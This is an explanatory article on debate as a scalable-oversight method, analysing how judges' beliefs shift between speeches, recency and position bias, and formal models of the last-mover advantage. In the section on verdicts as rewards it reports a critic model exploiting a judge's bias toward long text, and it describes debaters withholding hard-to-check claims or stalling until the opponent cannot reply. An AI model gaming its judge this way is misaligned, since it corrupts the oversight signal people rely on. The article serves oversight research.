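# How judges' beliefs shift across rounds of debate, and which protocols reduce recency effects

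## Debate as an oversight method and why speaking order matters

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers to a question. A judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is correct, and the debater who argued for that answer is rewarded. Debate is meant to work even when the judge knows much less than the debaters, because each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

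When debaters take turns, one of them has to speak last. The judge's confidence shifts with each speech, and the final verdict may mostly reflect the last one. The evidence is mixed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that a language-model judge tended to side with the second of two debaters speaking in turn. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it did not. These results are hard to interpret partly because "siding with the last speaker" can mean at least four different things.

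### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from the problem that human feedback fails when people can't judge the work. A person who cannot program a robot to do a backflip can still recognize a good backflip, but on harder tasks the flaw in an answer may be too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its objection might be bogus, so the first system needs a chance to reply. The dispute continues until it reaches a claim small enough for a human to check.

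In a debate, both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads everything and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by letting the other's false claim go unchallenged. In training, one model plays both sides of this game many times. After training, users can read the model's answer without a debate.

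Debate as an oversight method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty should be the winning strategy at equilibrium, the point at which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and his co-authors treated the claim as one to test in each setting. They were hopeful partly because of an analogy with the board game Go. An amateur cannot say which move is best in a given position, but can watch two strong programs play the game out from there and count the score.

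"AI Safety via Debate" also includes a theorem in which an algorithm that runs in polynomial time replaces the human judge. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can settle the class of problems known as P. If a single system can give it a proof to check, it can settle NP. With two perfect debaters alternating for a polynomial number of statements, it can settle PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes perfect play in any game of limited length. The proof allows the judge to be chosen to suit the problem, but a real debate has to use the judges available, with whatever habits they have.

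In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters are asked for the best holiday destination. One names Alaska and the other names Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge could change sides at every step, so Irving and colleagues wanted the debate to continue until the losing debater had nothing left that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure earlier. If statements were still swinging the judge back and forth at the end, they wrote, the method would not be working, and researchers could detect this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

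### One debate, turn by turn

In this invented example, a judge must decide why the lighthouse keeper in a short story, which the judge has not read, let the lamp go out on the night of the wreck. Ada argues that the keeper did it on purpose, and Ben argues that he had run out of oil. A turn is one speech by one debater, and a round is one turn from each. The debate has two rounds, and Ada speaks first in both. After every turn, the judge states a credence, which is the probability the judge gives to an answer. The figures below are for Ada's answer. The judge's prior, which is the credence before anyone speaks, is 50%.

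Ada begins with a line from the keeper's diary, in which he wishes the ships would find some other harbour. The judge's credence rises to 70%. Ben replies that the entry is a year old and concerns the noise of the summer traffic, and he quotes a stores ledger showing that the keeper opened the last listed can of oil nine days before the wreck. The credence drops to 35%. In the second round, Ada quotes the salvage crew, who found two full cans under the stairs, and the credence rises to 75%. Ben points out that the quotation leaves open what was in the cans, and that the keeper had been painting the railings that month. The credence falls to 40%, time runs out, and Ben wins.

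A swing is a change in which answer the judge prefers. This debate had three swings after Ada's opening speech, each towards whoever had just spoken. This pattern suggests a recency effect but doesn't prove one, because an ideally rational judge may also move a long way when each speech adds important new information. The judge also gave a step-by-step judgment, with a figure after each turn. An end-of-sequence judgment, with one verdict after reading all four speeches, might have come out differently.

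### How experimenters set debates up

Ada and Ben held a sequential debate, in which the second speaker sees the first speaker's turn in each round before answering it. In a simultaneous debate, both speakers write their turns at the same time and can respond only to earlier rounds. Ben would have written his opening without knowing about the diary, so he could have explained it away only in his second speech. He would have written that speech without knowing about the cans, so the debate would have ended with the cans unanswered.

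Experiments have used both simultaneous and turn-based debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), debaters wrote simultaneously throughout. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), which used mostly human debaters, had simultaneous openings, after which the debaters took turns. Judges received both speeches in a round together, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away. Even when debaters write simultaneously, judges still read one speech before the other. In the transcripts from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024), one debater's argument always appeared above the other's, in both forms of debate.

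Debate is meant for debaters who are more capable than their judge. Hardly any such debaters existed in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who knew more than the judge instead. Michael's group and Khan's both did this by hiding a text from the judge. The usual material is QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues took science-fiction stories averaging some 27,700 characters and kept only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all readers got right with unlimited time. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the question and two answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation verified by the software, so the two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8% of an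 average story per round.

The arrangement is convenient because a right answer exists and the judge can seldom guess it beforehand, but it only tests unequal access to documents. Kenton and colleagues objected that future systems will also surpass people in reasoning and skill, so they added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge sees the same material as the debaters.

To test whether the opponent contributes anything, Michael's group introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is correct half the time. The consultant gets twice the space of one debater, so the amount of argument per round is the same as in debate. The group meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which human ratings of a model's outputs become its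 reward. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to give answers that sound right even when they are wrong. A judge who always believed the last expert to speak would believe every consultant, and so would be right half the time.

More recent work often gives the two debaters different roles. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)*, one system proposes an answer and a critic attacks it, with consultancy again as the baseline. The proposer has to speak first so that the critic has an answer to criticise, which means the speaking order can no longer be randomised.

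### Four reasons to end on the last speaker's side

Ben may have won because his last argument was better. Perhaps the cans did hold paint, and anyone who had read the whole story would blame the missing oil. In that case the judge was right to side with him, and a protocol that made judges less responsive to late speeches would have led to the wrong verdict.

Alternatively, his argument was poor, but Ada had no turn left to show it. Suppose that two pages later the keeper's son fills a lamp from one of those cans. With one more speech, Ada would have brought the judge to 85%. The judge properly weighed everything the debaters had put forward, so the fault was in the schedule. This is the last-mover advantage, the benefit of speaking when the opponent can no longer reply. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) used a simple formal model to show that this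 advantage exists even with an unbiased judge. Carro and colleagues point out that the second speaker also gets an extra opportunity to attack. Over three sequential rounds, the second speaker can respond to three opposing speeches and the first speaker to only two, while in a simultaneous debate each can respond to two. Judges who are free to stop the debate can also create the problem themselves. Some judges in Michael's experiment changed their minds and ended the debate at once, so nobody could answer their new reasoning. Fixing this requires a change of procedure, such as simultaneous turns or a compulsory extra round after the judge's belief swings.

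Now suppose that Ada had nothing more to add, and that a reader who weighed the four speeches evenly would put her answer at 60%. The judge says 40% because Ben's point about the paint is fresher in memory than the diary. This is a recency effect, in which later arguments count for more than the same arguments would if heard earlier. (Psychologists call extra weight on earlier arguments a primacy effect.) Giving Ada another turn would not fix the problem, because she would then speak last and the verdict would shift toward her answer. The way the judge reads, records and combines the arguments needs to change.

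The last possibility is position bias, which doesn't depend on memory or argument. A judge may prefer the answer in a certain place, such as second on the list, regardless of its content. Khan and colleagues describe a judge with this bias as one that keeps choosing answer A over answer B even after the experimenter swaps the arguments attached to them. Labels can also bias a judge. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation (2024)* reports separate tests of whether the language model GPT-3.5 prefers certain positions in the prompt, certain words for naming the two sides, or the side that speaks last.

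Position bias has the simplest remedy of the four. The experimenter can assign places at random, so that the bias at least favours neither answer on average, or use an order swap, which means showing the judge the same arguments in both orders and combining the two verdicts. An order swap requires speeches that make sense in either order, as they do within each round of a simultaneous debate. In a sequential debate, as Carro's group notes, the second speaker is replying to the first, so reversing the speeches produces nonsense. The swap is therefore unavailable in the format where a last word that the opponent cannot answer is the greatest concern. The experimenter can still swap the answers' labels or the order in which they are listed, which would detect a preference for a label or list position but not for later speeches.

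If second speakers win 60% of sequential debates, the cause could be the chance to reply, recency, position bias, or a mixture. Repeating the debates on the same questions with simultaneous speeches helps to separate these explanations. If the advantage disappears, the chance to reply probably caused it. If it remains, recency or position bias is the more likely cause, since the judge still reads one speech after the other.

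### When the verdict becomes a reward

A judge's errors matter more in training than in a single debate, because the debaters learn from the verdicts and will learn whatever wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each problem; the solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic's was the remainder. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic was winning on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. There is no obvious reason why debaters would not also learn to exploit a bias related to speaking order.

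In a hypothetical example, the correct side wins 80% of debates before a judge who weighs the speeches evenly. If one verdict in five instead goes to the last speaker regardless of content, the correct side wins 84% of the time when it speaks last and 64% when it speaks first, a 20-point difference due only to speaking order. Randomizing the order brings the average to 74% and gives neither answer a systematic advantage, but the correct side's lead over the incorrect side still shrinks from 60 points to 48. If the critic always speaks last, a sound solution loses 36% of the time instead of 20%.

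So far the debaters have not changed their behaviour. But a debater can adapt to its assigned place in the speaking order, and under this reward a model in Ben's position has reason to hold back the claim that is hardest to check until Ada has no turn left to answer it.

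## How a rational judge's confidence moves from round to round

A judge leans too far towards the last speaker if they lean further than Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, would justify. A judge who follows the rule may still change sides several times in one debate, but some patterns should not appear over many debates.

### Adding up the arguments

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. If the judge's credence in an answer is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a credence of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. Each argument has a likelihood ratio: the probability that the argument would turn up if Ada's answer is correct, divided by the probability that it would turn up if Ben's is. The judge multiplies the odds by this ratio. On the log-odds scale, the multiplication becomes addition:

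new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

Suppose Ada and Ben hold a shorter debate of three speeches, and the judge starts at 0.50. Ada opens with an argument worth 4:1 in her favour, Ben answers with one worth 3:1 in his, and Ada closes with one worth 2:1 in hers. The odds on Ada's answer go from 1 to 4, then 4/3, then 8/3, so the judge's credence in it goes to 0.80, then 0.57, then 0.73. The natural logarithm of the final odds is the sum of the arguments' log weights, 1.39 − 1.10 + 0.69 = 0.98. Reordering the arguments doesn't change this sum, so the judge still finishes at 0.73, although the credences along the way differ.

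Now take a judge with a crude recency effect, who counts the last argument twice.

| Order of arguments | Credence after each speech | Final credence if the last argument counts twice |
|---|---|---|
| Ada 4:1, Ben 3:1, Ada 2:1 | 0.80, 0.57, 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Ada 4:1, Ada 2:1, Ben 3:1 | 0.80, 0.89, 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Ben 3:1, Ada 2:1, Ada 4:1 | 0.25, 0.40, 0.73 | 0.91 |

The other three possible orders each end on one of the same three arguments, so they give the same results. The biased judge's final credence varies by 44 points on the same evidence, and Ben wins if his argument comes last.

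Fixed weights add up like this only if the arguments are independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, hearing one argument does not change the chance of hearing another. Replies often break this condition. For example, Ben's remark that the diary entry was a year old matters only because Ada had quoted the diary. The weight of an argument then depends on what the judge has already heard. A rational judge with the same total information still reaches the same credence, but that credence can rise and fall along the way when arguments interact.

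### Debaters choose what the judge sees

A debater picks the most useful evidence, so a judge who treats it as a random sample will shift their confidence too far. Suppose five independent facts in the lighthouse story bear on the keeper's motive. Each has a 40% chance of looking incriminating if Ada is right and a 10% chance if Ben is. If a fact drawn at random looks incriminating, it favors Ada by 4:1.

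But Ada searches all five facts. She finds at least one incriminating fact 92% of the time if she is right and 41% of the time if she is wrong. Producing one therefore favors her side by only about 2.25:1, which should move the judge from 0.50 to 0.69 instead of 0.80. With ten facts to search, producing one favors her side by about 1.5:1. If she has five to search and can't produce an incriminating one, that counts against her by more than 7:1.

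In Kovařík and Carey's formal model, the judge updates correctly on the facts that the debaters reveal, but the formula leaves out that the debaters chose those facts. A real judge must also consider that choice. Before Ben speaks, the judge already knows that he will argue for his answer. The judge learns from how strong his argument is compared with the one he could have made if he were wrong.

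### The expected next credence

Before Ben replies, the judge's credence in Ada's answer is 0.80. If Ben gives a strong reply 75% of the time when he is right and 25% of the time when he is wrong, a strong reply is 3:1 evidence for his answer. The judge should give a 35% chance to hearing one, which would lower the credence in Ada's answer to 0.57. A weak reply would raise it to 0.92, because a debater with the right answer would usually have done better. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 0.80, the same as the judge's current credence.

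A rational judge's present credence in Ada's answer equals the credence the judge expects to have after the next speech. For example, a judge who expects to be at 0.70 after Ben's speech should be at 0.70 already. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property holds because the chance of hearing a particular speech, multiplied by the credence in Ada's answer after hearing it, is the probability that the judge hears that speech and Ada is right. Adding these products over all possible speeches gives the probability that Ada is right, which is the present credence.

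A regular move towards each speaker in turn therefore violates the martingale property. A judge can move this way by ignoring selection and treating the fact a speaker chooses to show as a random draw. Before Ada chooses among her five facts, such a judge's credence is 0.50. Two times in three, Ada shows an incriminating fact and the judge's credence rises to 0.80; otherwise it falls to 0.40. The average is 0.67, an expected rise of 17 points just because it is Ada's turn.

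However, this judge shows no recency effect, because every speech gets the same exaggerated weight wherever it comes and the final credence is the same in any order. A judge who leans towards each speaker in turn is updating wrongly or has wrong expectations about the debaters, but the cause need not be memory or order.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Researchers can test for such errors without knowing how strong each argument was. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) compared movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in credence, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is 0.25 at a credence of 0.50 and zero at certainty. For a rational judge, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so a judge who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be becoming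 more certain.

The proof starts from the fact that movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q), where p is the credence now and q is the credence after the next speech. The first factor is known before the speech, and the second averages zero because of the martingale property, so the product averages zero too. For example, averaged over Ben's two possible replies, movement and the fall in uncertainty are each 0.028.

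In the three-speech debate, the squared changes are 0.090, 0.052 and 0.024, for a total movement of about 0.167. Uncertainty falls from 0.250 to 0.198, a drop of about 0.052. The judge followed Bayes' rule exactly, but movement is more than three times the fall in uncertainty because Ben happened to have a strong reply. If his reply had been weak, uncertainty would have fallen by much more than the movement at that step. The differences between movement and the fall in uncertainty cancel only on average.

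A single judge's path is evidence of irrationality only if it is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, from a prior of 0.50, a rational person's movement exceeds about 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. In the longer lighthouse debate, the judge went from 50% to 70%, 35%, 75% and 40%. That is a movement of 0.445, while uncertainty fell by 0.01. At the same pace, the judge would need about a dozen speeches in total to reach 1.31.

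With many debates, the researcher can average the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty, then divide that average by its standard error to test whether it differs from zero. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend total movement of at least 3 across the data, which would take 18 debates like the three-speech one. That is enough for the test statistic to be reliable, but detecting a modest bias takes far more data. In their simulations with 100 sequences of up to 100 signals each, which is much longer than a debate, the test had only a 62% chance of detecting a person who overweighted every signal by a fifth. In real data, they found that the beliefs of 3,408 forecasters predicting 291 geopolitical events moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty warranted.

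The test has weaknesses that matter for debate. Steps that start from 0.50 contribute nothing, because 2p − 1 is zero there. Many debates start at 0.50, and in those the test does not measure the effect of the first speech at all. Random noise in the reported credences counts as excess movement and adds twice its variance at each step. The test also does not account for who was speaking.

The martingale property allows a more direct check. The next change in credence should average zero even after it is multiplied by any quantity the judge already knew, and the judge usually knows who speaks next. A researcher can therefore count each change as positive if it moves towards the speaker and negative if it moves away. In the longer lighthouse debate, the changes are +20, +35, +40 and +35 points. Over many debates, these signed changes would average zero for a rational judge with accurate expectations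 of the debaters.

### Language models against the benchmark

Recent experiments have applied such checks to language models, mostly outside debate. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models a series of biology results and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. To test for order effects, they placed one telling result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral ones. Claude Opus 5 gave the telling result 0.27 decibans more weight when it came later. Decibans are a logarithmic unit in which ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, so 0.27 decibans would move a credence from 0.50 to about 0.515. GPT-5.6-Sol showed no clear order effect, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without written reasoning, gave the result 0.69 decibans more weight when it came first.

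Both frontier models nevertheless updated their beliefs more than the outcomes justified. A judge like this could change its confidence too much after every speech while giving the last one little extra weight.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a clearer recency effect in open-weight models that solved arithmetic problems after reading messages proposing an answer. A rational reader would keep the prior log-odds in full and add the weight of the message, but the nine models kept only 0.20 to 0.65 of the prior log-odds. If each message shrinks the effect of what came before, a second message should weigh more than the first. In trials with two messages it did, though by less than the theory predicted. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, derive the same effect for people who underweight their prior at every step,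 whose beliefs come to reflect the most recent signals.

These two sets of models may differ partly in ability. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), larger and more capable pre-trained models revised their credences more coherently. Training can also help. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant that recommends options to a user, and found that shuffling the evidence from the first four rounds made no difference to the trained models. None of these tasks has two sides answering each other, so they show how models combine evidence but not how they would judge a debate.

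*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used debates in which two copies of a model argued opposite sides and a separate model, usually GPT-4o, gave a credence for each step. The score is the slope from a regression of the change in credence on the credence before it. A rational reader should score zero. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. A judge who follows each speaker in turn should get a negative score, since the credence is high after one debater speaks and drops after the other replies.

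On forecasting questions, the debate scores for 18 combinations of model and prompt ranged from −0.09 to +0.06, and none differed significantly from zero. When the question was whether a conference would accept a paper, all 18 scores were positive, 11 of them significantly. Neither result suggests that the judge's confidence swung back and forth between rounds.

This is weak evidence against recency, though. The regression leaves out who was speaking, and the observing model gave every credence in one pass, with the whole transcript in its context. It was instructed to consider only the steps up to each point, but the ending was already in its context when it gave its first credence, which could easily smooth out the swings.

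### What a test of recency has to record

If a judge reports a credence only at the end of each round, a researcher can't tell how much each speaker changed it. Suppose Ada always raises the judge's credence by 20 points and Ben always lowers it by 20, so that it goes from 0.50 to 0.70 and back in every round. The researcher sees 0.50 every time and might conclude that the debate had no effect. The movement test would not help, because it uses only the recorded credences. To measure each speaker's effect, the researcher needs to record who spoke in each turn and the judge's credence after it, before the judge sees the next turn.

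Even a complete record of one debate leaves the cause open. Imagine a forgetful judge who keeps only half of the accumulated log-odds at each new speech. Ada's 4:1 opening takes this judge to 0.80, and Ben's 3:1 reply takes the judge down to 0.40. A judge with a perfect memory who overrated Ben's reply as worth 6:1 would land in the same place. (Psychologists have a more detailed model of when people behave in either way.)

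Changing the order of the arguments distinguishes a forgetful judge from one who overreacts, because only the forgetful judge has a recency effect. The forgetful judge ends at 0.62 when the three arguments are in their original order and at 0.40 when Ben's argument is moved to the end. A judge who overreacts by doubling the weight of every argument ends at 0.88 in both cases.

The experimenter should also randomise who speaks first. If the critic always speaks last, a run of wins for the last speaker could simply mean that critics have the easier job. Randomising solves that problem but leaves the last-mover advantage in place. The cleanest comparison takes speeches that the debaters wrote simultaneously, swaps their order, and shows each order to a separate group of judges or to fresh copies of the same model. If the order carries no information, rational judges in both groups should finish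 at the same credence on average, and the experimenter can check this without knowing how strong any of the arguments were.

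## When even a rational judge sides with the last speaker

The last-mover advantage doesn't depend on any bias in the judge. Kovařík and Carey's model is simple enough to show how large the advantage can be. Its debaters can't lie and its judge forgets nothing, so any effect of speaking order comes from the rules of the debate.

### Feature debate

In the model, which Kovařík and Carey call feature debate, a world is an infinite list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The true answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of the features, and for a yes-or-no question it is either 1 or 0. Both debaters know the value of every feature. They choose their answers at the same time, and the first speaker is chosen at random. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals the value of one new feature. Debaters have no reason to lie, because the opponent could point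 out the lie and the judge could check that feature.

The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly, except that it ignores the fact that debaters choose which features to reveal. It has patience for only 2N features. Each debater's payoff is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between the debater's own answer and that belief.

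Ada and Ben, the debaters from the lighthouse example, could play a one-round version. Ada can reveal the diary entry or the full cans, and Ben can reveal the entry's date or the painting of the railings. Suppose the judge's final credence in Ada's answer depends on the pair of facts like this:

| | Ben reveals the date | Ben reveals the painting |
|---|---|---|
| Ada reveals the diary | 0.30 | 0.70 |
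| Ada reveals the cans | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If Ben speaks last, he can answer the diary with its date and the cans with the painting. Ada's best opening is the cans, and the judge ends with a 0.40 probability that she is right. If Ada speaks last, she can choose the fact that Ben has not explained away. Ben's best opening is the date, so she shows the cans, and the judge's probability ends at 0.60. A judge who accepts any answer with a probability above 0.50 sides with the last speaker both times.

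The same thing happens with any table of this kind. Write φ(x, y) for the judge's final credence when Ada reveals x and Ben reveals y. The lowest credence Ben can force after seeing x is at most φ(x, y), and the highest Ada can force after seeing y is at least φ(x, y). Because this holds for every x and y,

max over x of (min over y of φ) ≤ min over y of (max over x of φ).

The left side is the result when Ben speaks last, and the right side is the result when Ada does. The inequality also holds for N rounds, so in feature debate, speaking last never hurts a debater and may help.

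Kovařík and Carey prove that when the speaking order is random, the debaters' best answers are exactly the numbers between these two results, here 0.40 to 0.60. If Ben answers 0.40 and Ada claims 1.0, she loses 0.6 when he speaks last and 0.2 when she does. If she answers 0.60 instead, she loses 0.2 when he speaks last and wins 0.2 when she does. When both answers lie in the interval, the second speaker's payoff equals the distance between them. This last-mover advantage exists even when both debaters play perfectly.

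### A judge who changes sides every turn

Kovařík and Carey also describe "unstable debates", where the outcome stays uncertain until the end. In their example, the question is whether an odd number of K features equal 1. Suppose there are eleven features, each with a 1% chance of being 1 and otherwise 0. If n of them are still hidden, the chance that an odd number of the hidden ones equal 1 is (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/2.

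Before anyone speaks, the judge's credence in "odd" is therefore about 0.10. Ada, who argues for "odd", reveals a feature equal to 1. The judge expects no other feature to equal 1, so the credence jumps to 0.91. Ben then reveals a second feature equal to 1, and the credence falls to 0.08. When Ada reveals a third, it rises to 0.93. The judge is confident after every turn and always agrees with whoever has just spoken.

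Suppose all eleven features equal 1, which makes Ada right, and the debate lasts five rounds. If both debaters reveal a 1 every time and Ben speaks last, the judge has seen ten of the features and is 99% sure of the wrong answer. If Ada speaks last, she can always leave the judge at least 91% sure of the right answer. With eleven rounds, the order would not matter, because either debater could reveal all eleven features alone.

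The judge's swings in this example come more from bad luck than from poor reasoning. In about 90% of worlds none of the eleven features equals 1, and only about one world in 190 has two or more, so repeated swings should be very rare. They would be common if the judge wrongly believed that 1s were rare. Kovařík and Carey note that behaviour that occurs only in unusual worlds in their examples could become the norm with a biased judge.

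The swings get larger when the judge allows for how the debaters select evidence, so a failure to do so doesn't explain them. If Ada shows a 1 whenever one exists, the judge learns from seeing it only that there is at least one, which puts the credence in "odd" at 0.95. If Ben then shows a second 1, the credence falls to 0.03.

A debate on the same kind of question can also fail without any swings in the judge's belief. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge stays at 0.50 until a debater reveals the last relevant feature. Unless one debater has enough turns to reveal them all, the best answer for both debaters is one half, which is always off by one half.

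### Independent arguments

The last-mover advantage disappears when the arguments are independent evidence, because their weights add in log-odds. Ada and Ben each do best by using their own N strongest facts, so neither gains by waiting to see what the other does. Kovařík and Carey show that both speaking orders lead to the same final belief, and that this belief is the only optimal answer.

Independence also lets a judge stop early, as long as each debater uses their strongest arguments first. Suppose the judge favours Ada's answer by 20:1, three rounds remain, and Ben's latest argument was worth 2:1. None of his remaining arguments can be stronger than that, so together they are worth at most 8:1. Even if Ada says nothing more, the judge will still favour her answer by at least 2.5:1, so the judge can end the debate. In general, the judge can stop once the losing debater can no longer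 move the odds past 1:1.

If the judge knows how many facts bear on the question, they can use the same reasoning to limit how far the verdict can be from the truth. Suppose seven facts matter, the debaters have revealed four, and neither debater's last argument was worth more than 1.5:1. The three unheard facts can change the odds by a factor of at most about 3.4, so a judge who finishes at 8:1 would still be at 2.4:1 or better after hearing everything.

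Both calculations fail if a debater has been saving a strong argument, though the stopping rule discourages this because the debate may end before the debater can use it. Both also fail in the unstable debate, where later facts don't get weaker and the tenth 1 moves the judge's log-odds further than the first.

### Running out of turns

A limit on turns causes two more problems in the model. The first is that some questions need more turns from one side. Suppose that Ada's answer is right only if eleven conditions all hold, and that each has an even chance of holding. All eleven do hold, but she can show only five of them in five rounds, so the judge's credence in her answer rises from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 64. Ben only has to avoid mentioning any of the eleven, which he can do by filling his turns with irrelevant facts.

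Debaters can also stall. Kovařík and Carey add an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to a question, and the judge at first ignores both. When Ben reveals the problem, the judge's belief in Ada's answer drops to zero, and Ada has to use a turn to reveal the fix. If each fix takes several facts to establish, one of Ben's turns can use up several of Ada's. In a ten-round debate where Ada needs four turns for her own case, three problems that each take two turns to fix would use up her other six.

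Stalling works especially well on the last turn, because Ada can't answer a problem that Ben raises then. She could protect herself by revealing fixes in advance, but she would waste a turn on every problem that Ben never raised.

### Reversing the order as a test

Kovařík and Carey use the last-mover advantage as a sign of error in the judge's beliefs. Let δ be the difference between the judge's final beliefs in the two speaking orders. Because the two beliefs are δ apart, at least one of them must be wrong by at least δ/2. In the one-round lighthouse debate δ is 0.20, so the larger error is at least 0.10. In the unstable debate δ is at least 0.81, so the larger error is at least 0.40. (A debater's payoff can change by as much as 2δ, because moving the judge's belief towards one answer also moves it away from the other.) To run this test, an experimenter has to let the debaters argue again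 in the new order, because swapping the order of the old speeches would test only for the judge's own biases.

A large gap indicates a problem with the debate, but a small gap doesn't show that the judge reached the right answer. In the example with eleven conditions, the judge ends at 1 in 64 whoever speaks first, so the gap is zero even though the judge is almost certain of the wrong answer. The same failure can happen when the evidence is independent. If Ada has one fact worth 4:1 and Ben has one worth 3:1 and five more worth 2:1, a one-round debate leaves the probability of Ada's answer at 0.57 in either order. All the evidence together would put it at 0.04.

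For debates between language models, the test is therefore more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one. A second-speaker advantage like the one Carro and colleagues found should worry a designer, but their judge may have had its own order biases, and the δ/2 bound assumes a judge with none.

### What debaters gain from larger claims

Feature debate leaves out much of what real debaters do, such as lying, summarising, and committing to a general claim that the opponent then attacks. Kovařík and Carey think commitments and high-level claims are probably essential to the success of debate. In their example, one debater says that a brown patch in a picture is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. The debaters narrow the dispute to the colour of one pixel, which the judge can check.

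Claims like these would remove the instability from the question about eleven features. Suppose Ben falsely says that an even number of them equal 1. Ada asks him whether the count is odd or even among the first six and among the last five. At least one of his two statements must be false, and Ada, who knows every feature, picks a false one and asks him to split that group again. After at most four splits they are arguing about a single feature. The judge checks that feature and doesn't have to guess the others. The same method works for the eleven conditions that must all hold.

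The halving works because Ada can tell which of Ben's statements is false. Researchers call a long argument obfuscated when a debater can't find the false step in it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for this case. The first debater, Alice, splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The second debater, Bob, may object that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the sub-claims, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim by a weighted random draw, and the debate continues on that one until it reaches something a human can judge.

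Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that two-thirds do and the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it. If Bob checks one of the papers she counts at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her, even without knowing where the error is. If she says that only 50 do, a single misreported paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he should object instead.

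Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 in the two-thirds case and 11 for a claim that needs eleven conditions to hold. The odd-or-even question also scores 11 if Alice lists the features one by one, because changing any of them reverses the answer. Splitting the features into two groups lowers the score to 2.

If sensitivity stays below a limit ρ through d levels of splitting, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate. With a limit of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, whereas checking everything could mean reading 99³, or about 970,000, final claims. But Alice can lose even when she is honest. If her claim is true but rests on 50 of 99 papers, she has to find a sturdier argument for it to win.

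### Judges who expect debaters to be selective

Before AI debate existed, the economics paper *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studied which rules help an uninformed listener learn the most from two informed debaters. In its example, each of five facts favours one side, and the listener wants to side with the majority but has time to hear only two. If one debater has to present both facts, the best rule gives the wrong verdict in four of the 32 possible combinations. If each debater presents one fact at the same time, the best rule makes the equivalent of five errors. If one debater replies to the other, the best rule makes three.

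The listener can't get this result by counting facts, because each side always has one. Under the best rule, only certain replies defeat a given opening. If the first debater cites fact 1, the second wins only by citing fact 2. A debater who replies with fact 3 in effect admits that fact 2 favours the opponent. Glazer and Rubinstein found that people already argue a little like this. Half of a group of students thought the best reply to evidence of falling education levels in Bangkok was evidence of rising levels in Manila, rather than in Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City.

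Under this rule, the second speaker wins 15 of the 32 combinations and the first wins 17. Speaking last need not be an advantage if the judge decides in advance what will count as a reply. In this example, the reply also makes the verdict more accurate.

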